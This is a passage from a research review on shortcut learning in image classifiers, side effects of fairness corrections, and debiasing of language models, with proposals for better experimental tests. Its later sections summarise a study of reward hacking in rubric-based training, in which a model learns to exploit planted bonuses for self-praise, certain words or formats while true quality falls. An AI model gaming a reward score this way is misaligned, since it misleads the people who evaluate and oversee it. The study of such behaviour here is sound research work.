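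Alavi then added four more shortcuts and covered only the original four. On images where only new shortcuts were reversed, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 47.3%. It fell significantly in 11 of the 15 groups of these images. In the other four groups, only one shortcut was reversed, and the three new ones that still pointed the right way were enough to prevent a significant drop.

A rough calculation gives almost the same average. If the four uncovered shortcuts are about equally strong and the core has almost no effect, the network should get the four groups with one reversed shortcut right, the six groups with two reversed right about half the time, and the five groups with three or four reversed wrong. The average is then 7/15, or 46.7%.

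The reverse experiment had a similar result. When Alavi covered only the four new shortcuts, accuracy on images where only the original four were reversed fell from 98% to 48.6%.

### Smaller effects in photographs

Alavi also pasted photographed birds onto land and water scenes and added a watermark to some of the images. The background matched the type of bird in 95% of training images, and the watermark matched it in 90%. The network was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, so it could recognize the birds much better than the small network could recognize cats and dogs.

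Covering the background reduced accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was reversed. Covering the watermark reduced accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was reversed. Worst-group accuracy, however, rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background covered, to 85.8% with the watermark covered, and to 98.2% with both covered.

With the background covered, the group with only the watermark reversed scored 93.5% and the worst group scored 93.4%. With the watermark covered, the equivalent figures were 86.2% and 85.8%. The rule predicts that the two figures in each pair will be close, because a covered shortcut should no longer affect the answer. It also predicts smaller losses when the core is strong, and the losses here are much smaller than in the cat and dog test.

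The guarantee about the worst group depends on edits that leave the core intact. Alavi tested this by sometimes pasting in a bird of the other type without changing the label. With only the background protected, doing this in 5% of the edits reduced worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%, slightly below the accuracy with no protection. Automatic image editors can make this mistake, so designers need to check a sample of the edits.

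Alavi's paper is a single-author preprint. He discloses that he used AI tools to develop the theoretical model, draft the proofs, design and run the experiments, and write the code. A separate AI review checked the proofs, and he corrected the errors it found. The proofs of the additive rule and the failure condition are short enough to check by hand, so the use of AI is a minor concern there. The experiments are harder to check, and other researchers need to replicate them.

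### Testing every combination

Li and colleagues measured the gap for each cue separately because worst-group accuracy mainly reflects images where every cue misleads. But the separate gaps are also incomplete. When Alavi repeated the UrbanCars test, JTT widened the object gap from 10.1 to 16.4 points but raised worst-group accuracy from 20% to 71.2%. A team that looked only at the object gap might have abandoned JTT despite that improvement. Worst-group accuracy alone wouldn't have shown that some images had become harder for the network. Testing every combination of reversed cues reveals both changes.

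The number of combinations doubles with each added cue. Eight cues produce 256 combinations, all of which Alavi tested, but twenty produce more than a million. The additive rule may reduce the testing needed. In the test with four cues, Alavi measured how much reversing each one changed the network's score on each image, then added these effects together to predict accuracy with several reversed. The predictions accounted for 99.6% of the variation in accuracy between groups. If designers know which cues to reverse, they could therefore measure each reversal separately, estimate the effects of combinations, and check some of those combinations directly.

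Misleading cues are harder to find when several point to the same answer. A common test changes one cue and counts how often the classifier changes its prediction. Suppose the core feature has strength 1 and two misleading cues have strength 0.8 each. The margin is 2.6 when all three agree, 1.0 when one misleading cue is reversed, and −0.6 when both are. Reversing either cue alone doesn't change the prediction, so the test misses both, even though together they can make the classifier wrong. Measuring the margin reveals both cues, because each reversal lowers it by 1.6.

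When the cat and dog images contained eight shortcuts, changing any one of them altered at most 1.3% of predictions. A search that counted changed predictions found no shortcuts in three of five runs. A search that measured changes in the margin found all eight in every run. Training with those eight covered brought worst-group accuracy to 71.2%.

Tests can also miss a shortcut that a network learns later than another. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports this limitation in its measure of how readily a network learns a shortcut. In one of Alavi's runs on the bird photographs, an automated search found the watermark only after he had covered the background. Designers should therefore repeat the search after each new constraint, because it may now find a cue that had seemed harmless.

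## Tests on fairness corrections and language models

Fairness researchers often correct a system for one trait, such as sex, and sometimes measure how it treats people who differ in another, such as race. They call any such trait a "protected attribute", whether or not they have corrected for it. A correction tries to shrink the gap in how the system treats groups that differ in one trait, and that gap is the nearest equivalent here to an attribute held by a constraint.

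### Correcting for one of two traits

Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*, tested eleven correction methods on five datasets, with tasks such as predicting a person's income or whether a defendant will reoffend. Each dataset records sex and either race or age. They corrected a classifier for one trait and measured the gap between groups on the other in three ways. The simplest is the difference in how often the classifier gives each group a favourable prediction, and the other two also account for people's actual outcomes. With four kinds of classifier, this gave 120 combinations per method, each run 20 times on different random splits of the data.

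On average, the gap on the other trait widened in 57.5% of combinations, but the rate varied widely between methods. The table shows six of the eleven methods.

| Method | What it does | Gap on the other trait widened | Widened with a large, significant effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair-SMOTE | Adds synthetic training examples to balance groups | 88.3% | 63.3% |
| ROC | Changes uncertain predictions to favour the disadvantaged group | 85.0% | 68.3% |
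| META | Builds fairness into the training objective | 81.7% | 69.2% |
| RW | Reweights the training examples | 49.2% | 2.5% |
| MAAT | Combines models trained for accuracy and for fairness | 29.2% | 4.2% |
| EOP | Changes some predictions to equalize error rates | 22.5% | 3.3% |

Without Fair-SMOTE, ROC and META, the average for the remaining eight methods is about 47%.

Chen and colleagues trace ROC's side effects to people who belong to one favoured group and one disadvantaged group, because the classifier tends to be least certain about them. In an invented example with four equally large groups, 50% of white men, 40% of non-white men, 40% of white women and 30% of non-white women get a favourable prediction, so men are 10 points ahead of women and white people are 10 points ahead of non-white people. If ROC lowers non-white men to 30% and raises white women to 50%, the gender gap disappears,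 but the racial gap doubles to 20 points. Raising both groups of women by 10 points would also have closed the gender gap, while leaving the racial gap at 10 points.

The gap on the uncorrected trait widened less often when the two traits were positively correlated, meaning that people in the favoured group on one trait were more often in the favoured group on the other. This makes sense because correcting one of two perfectly correlated traits corrects both. The gap widened in about 80% of cases in the credit card dataset, where the correlation was −0.07, and in about 37% in the reoffending dataset, where it was +0.07. Across all ten tasks, the rank correlation between the traits' correlation and how often the gap widened was −0.64, which is statistically significant.

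The evidence for this pattern is weaker than it looks. The ten tasks come from five datasets, and both tasks from a dataset have the same correlation between traits, so there are effectively only five data points. Averaging within datasets gives a rank correlation of −0.5, which is far from significant with five points. Two healthcare datasets with almost identical correlations also had quite different results, 69% and 50%.

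### Correcting both traits together

Chen and colleagues also applied each method to both traits at once and measured the largest gap between any two subgroups, such as white men and non-white women. MAAT narrowed this gap in 98.3% of combinations and RW in 90%, but ROC narrowed it in only 6.7% and META in 28.3%. On the simplest measure, ROC widened the gap by an average of 80% and META by 236%.

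If these two methods had damaged the second trait only because it was unprotected, correcting both traits should have removed most of the problem. The comparison is indirect because the subgroup gap and the single-trait gap are different measures, but it suggests that much of the damage comes from the methods themselves.

The second correction also reduced performance in a way that accuracy barely reflects. Accuracy fell by an average of 2.1% with one trait corrected and 2.4% with both. The F1-score, which in this study gives equal weight to performance on common and rare outcomes, fell by 0.8% with one and 1.7% with both. Two classifiers with the same accuracy may therefore have lost different amounts of useful performance.

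### What chance alone would produce

A disturbance with no preferred direction would make an untouched trait worse about half the time, so an average of 57.5% is weak evidence of displacement. Half may even be too low a benchmark, because Chen and colleagues measure the absolute size of each gap. A shift in either direction therefore widens a gap if it is more than twice the gap's original size, as when a gap of 0.01 shifts by 0.05.

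Counts of significant changes are more useful. If a method had no effect, a test at the usual 5% level would find a significant widening at most 2.5% of the time. RW, MAAT and EOP are close to this figure, but Fair-SMOTE, ROC and META are far above it, so these three clearly affect the second trait. On average, 29.1% of combinations had a large and significant widening. Chen and colleagues don't give a matching count of large and significant improvements, which would show whether the changes tend to go in one direction.

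The study also can't show whether harm concentrates as the number of uncorrected traits falls. Each dataset has two traits, so correcting one leaves only one that any displaced unfairness could affect.

### Four debiasing techniques on ten language models

Language models allow tests with more traits. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, applied four debiasing techniques to ten models with between 1 and 7 billion parameters. Each run targeted stereotypes about one trait (gender, race, religion or profession), and they measured stereotypes about all four. Two techniques subtract a direction associated with the targeted bias from the model's internal activations, at one layer or at the last five. The third, BiasEdit, changes some of the model's weights, and the fourth adds an instruction to the prompt.

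They used StereoSet, a benchmark that gives a model a sentence with a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and an unrelated continuation. The *stereotype score*, SS, is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers the stereotypical continuation to the anti-stereotypical one, so 50 is neutral. The *language modeling score*, LMS, is the percentage in which it prefers at least one of these two to the unrelated continuation. The ICAT score combines them:

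$$\mathrm{ICAT} = \mathrm{LMS} \times \frac{\min(\mathrm{SS},\, 100 - \mathrm{SS})}{50}.$$

In Chand and colleagues' headline result, ICAT fell significantly in 31.5% of the 480 measurements on untargeted traits and rose significantly in only 20.6% of the 160 measurements on targeted ones. These figures don't establish displacement, because they compare harm to one set of traits with improvement in another. It would be more useful to compare the declines in untargeted traits with the number of untargeted measurements that improved significantly, which they don't give.

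ICAT can also fall while stereotyping decreases. A model with a language score of 90 and a stereotype score of 60 has an ICAT of 72. If debiasing lowers these scores to 80 and 58, ICAT falls to 67.2.

The journal version of *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2026) reports that the stereotype score on untargeted traits fell in nearly half of the runs. The score on targeted traits fell no more often, in 78 of 160 runs, which is about what an undirected disturbance would produce. BiasEdit lowered the targeted score in 72.5% of its runs, but the other techniques did so in only 35% to 45% of theirs. Only the 78 successful runs can show displacement, because the others did not protect the targeted traits. Stereotyping on untargeted traits increased in 35 of those 78 runs, or 45%.

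When the target was race, one run raised the stereotype score for religion by 23 points, and another lowered it by more than 13. The benchmark has only 78 examples about religion, so 23 points is about 18 answers. Chand and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and rely mainly on patterns across models. They calculated the significance of individual runs with what they call a simulated t-test, so the 31.5% figure also depends on how realistic the simulated scores were.

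The title refers to a theorem that no optimization algorithm does best on average across all possible problems. The hypothesis in the 2025 preprint was that targeted corrections "will inevitably" cause side effects. The journal version says only that they can. It also says that the theorem's assumptions don't apply directly to debiasing, which seems right given how many untargeted scores improved.

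### Training on edited text

In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Zheng, Guerrerio and colleagues (2026) edited Wikipedia text in three ways. In two versions, they removed either the stereotypical sentences about a chosen group or every sentence that mentioned it. In the third, they swapped references to different groups, such as men and women. They then trained two small language models, TinyBERT and GPT-2, on the edited text and measured stereotype scores for six groups.

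They emphasize that stereotyping of other groups often increased, but in their tables it decreased more often. When they removed sentences from the full text and trained the models from scratch, they obtained 120 scores for groups other than the target. By a count from those tables, 39 moved away from the neutral value of 50, 80 moved towards it and one stayed the same.

They also gave a larger model, LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, further training on text with all mentions of women removed.

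| Group | Stereotype score before | Stereotype score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women (target) | 70.72 | 66.30 | −4.42 |
| Men | 65.48 | 65.01 | −0.47 |
| Black people | 64.14 | 65.43 | +1.29 |
| White people | 67.70 | 65.12 | −2.58 |
| Christians | 69.75 | 71.03 | +1.28 |
| Muslims | 59.50 | 55.50 | −4.00 |

Two groups got worse, but the changes for the five untargeted groups add up to −4.48, a net improvement almost the same as the one for women. If a point on each score counts equally, the displacement share is about −1. Some of this may come from the extra training rather than the edit, because the comparison is with the original model, not one given the same training on unedited text.

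Several of the reported side effects are tiny. For example, removing stereotypical sentences about men raised TinyBERT's score for women from 51.53 to 51.89, but it also raised the score for Black people from 53.17 to 56.51. Zheng and colleagues used a single random seed and ran no significance tests on these scores, so they claim to show only directional trends. In three places, their text reports more stereotyping of Christians where their tables show less.

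The swapping experiment is hard to explain with a budget. Swapping references to Black and white people should barely change the proportion of stereotypes about religion, but TinyBERT's score for Muslims improved from 64.28 to 56.52, a larger change than most of the reported side effects.

### Gender training and ambiguous questions

The most consistent sign of harm comes from Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*. They trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to avoid gender bias, then tested them on nine traits, including disability, religion and physical appearance. They used Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model to prefer one answer in a pair over the other.

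The questions come from BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark. In one question, parents choose between two preschools, one with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the model has to say who is a good teacher. The ambiguous version gives no further information, so the right answer is "not answerable". The clear version adds that the man has more experience and the woman has bad reviews, which makes the man the right answer.

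Accuracy improved significantly on most traits when both types of question were combined. On ambiguous questions, however, accuracy for physical appearance fell significantly in all three models (*p* < 0.001 in each). There were also declines for sexual orientation and disability. A decline on the same trait in all three models is stronger evidence than a mix of gains and losses, but a low *p*-value doesn't mean a large effect. BBQ has 788 ambiguous questions about physical appearance, so if a tenth of the answers changed, a net fall of about 4 percentage points would be this significant.

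The training data may explain these results without displacement. Half of the training pairs taught the models to choose "not answerable" on ambiguous gender questions, and another quarter taught them to name a person instead of choosing "not answerable" on clear ones. If a model learned to choose "not answerable" mainly for gender but learned to name a person more widely, it would do better on clear questions about other traits and worse on ambiguous ones. Paraschou and colleagues also report improved response rates, which may account for some of the overall gain.

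Their literature review includes an example with a small side effect, in which Sheng and colleagues improved fairness on age by 21.05% and made it 1.85% worse on a second attribute.

### Spillover without a budget

Chand and colleagues attribute their results to *entangled* representations, meaning that a model uses overlapping internal features for different traits. Their two activation methods make this easy to describe. Let *h* be the model's internal state and *v* a direction of length 1 that represents gender bias. The correction replaces *h* with

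$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v.$$

If another direction *u* represents religious bias, the correction changes the state's component along *u* by

$$u \cdot h' - u \cdot h = -(u \cdot v)(h \cdot v).$$

The religious component does not change if the two directions are perpendicular. If their overlap, *u* · *v*, is 0.3 and the state has a gender component of 2, the religious component falls by 0.6. If the gender component is −2, the religious component rises by 0.6. The same correction can reduce stereotyping in one sentence and increase it in another. Real models are more complicated because later layers transform the change, but the formula shows that spillover can occur without a limited budget connecting the two traits.

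Chand and colleagues also suggest that strong interventions damage features the model uses for many purposes, which would explain why language scores fell in seven of the ten models. Zheng and colleagues looked for an explanation in how their models distribute attention over words, but found only small differences even where stereotype scores had changed.

Entanglement and a fixed quota lead to different predictions when designers add more constraints. Under a quota, protecting another attribute does more damage to each unprotected one when few remain. In the entanglement formula, the effect of removing *v* depends on how much it overlaps with *u*, and not on how many other traits designers have already corrected. A study that corrects one trait at a time can't distinguish these explanations.

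### Reward training with a planted flaw

Debiasing studies also differ from the budget models because most of the corrections don't involve an optimizer pursuing a flawed score. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied such an optimizer in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. In rubric-based training, one language model scores answers against written criteria, and another is trained to produce answers that score higher. They planted a known flaw by adding a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a particular feature: certain words, a blessing phrase, praise for the answer itself or a specific format. They measured quality with a separate score that excluded the bonus.

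Researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for health questions. In six of the eight settings, the model learned to exploit a bonus planted in its score as a flaw. The score with the bonus kept rising while a separate score levelled off or fell. The model scored 42.8 on a health benchmark before this training. Training without a planted bonus raised that to 47.4, and training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

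Wang and colleagues planted only one flaw in each run and penalized none of these features, so their results don't show whether suppressing one exploit would increase another. None of these experiments varied the number of penalties. A version with several planted flaws could vary that number, and the earlier model of limited movement gives two predictions for the results.

Suppose a model can exploit *m* features that all earn the same reward, and training caps the sum of squared changes at ρ². The model earns the most reward by increasing each feature by ρ/√*m*, or 0.71ρ when there are two. Penalizing one of the two heavily enough to suppress it lets the other rise by ρ, so the displacement share is 0.41. If training instead subtracts a fixed multiple of that sum from the reward, each feature's increase depends only on its own reward, and the displacement share is zero. A length penalty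 may therefore increase flattery under one training setup and have no effect on it under another.

A test of this would also have to run long enough. On the instruction dataset, the model began exploiting the bonus for certain words at about step 116, for a format at step 301 and for self-praise at step 478. It sooner exploited features that already tended to appear in good answers. If researchers penalized certain words and stopped at step 200, they might see no self-praise and wrongly conclude that the exploitation had not shifted to another feature.

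### What a decisive test needs

Researchers should add constraints one at a time, in a new random order for each run. Designers usually start with the attributes that are easiest to measure or most damaged. If harm then grows as constraints are added, the cause could be the number of constraints or the particular attributes left until last. Random orders help separate these explanations because each attribute is protected early in some runs and late in others. Researchers also need to check that each constraint works, since about half of the corrections in Chand and colleagues' experiments didn't lower the targeted stereotype score.

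Each step needs a control for chance. Researchers could retrain the system several times without a new constraint, or apply a sham correction, such as removing the same amount of text at random. The difference between the real and sham corrections would show how much of the damage is due to the constraint. Researchers should count significant improvements the same way as significant declines. Even then, counting only whether each measurement got better or worse is inefficient. If the true rate of decline were 60%, against 50% expected by chance, researchers would need about 200 independent measurements for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

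Researchers should compare the systems at equal proxy scores and again after training has converged, because the two comparisons can give opposite answers.

Some attributes should be held out, so that no constraint covers them and nobody uses them to tune the corrections. These attributes also need a measure that doesn't share the proxy's flaws. Wang and colleagues trained a model on the instruction dataset with a bonus for self-praise. It scored 23.7 on an instruction-following test, compared with 33.3 after training without a planted flaw. Yet it scored higher on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model compares answers, with 10.5 compared with 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's judge rewards some of the same features that the training rewarded.

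Finally, the test should report the displacement share with a margin of error, since a total across the unprotected attributes can reveal many small losses even if none is significant alone. Adding up the losses requires a common unit, which stereotype scores for different groups may not provide. Planted flaws with equal bonuses would be easier to compare. Researchers should also measure how strongly the system relies on each feature, because the image classifiers got worse on some images after losing a helpful cue but may not have relied more on the harmful one.

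The same design could test Wang and Huang's prediction that each added reward term reduces the effort spent on attributes still outside the reward, as long as the existing weights stay fixed.
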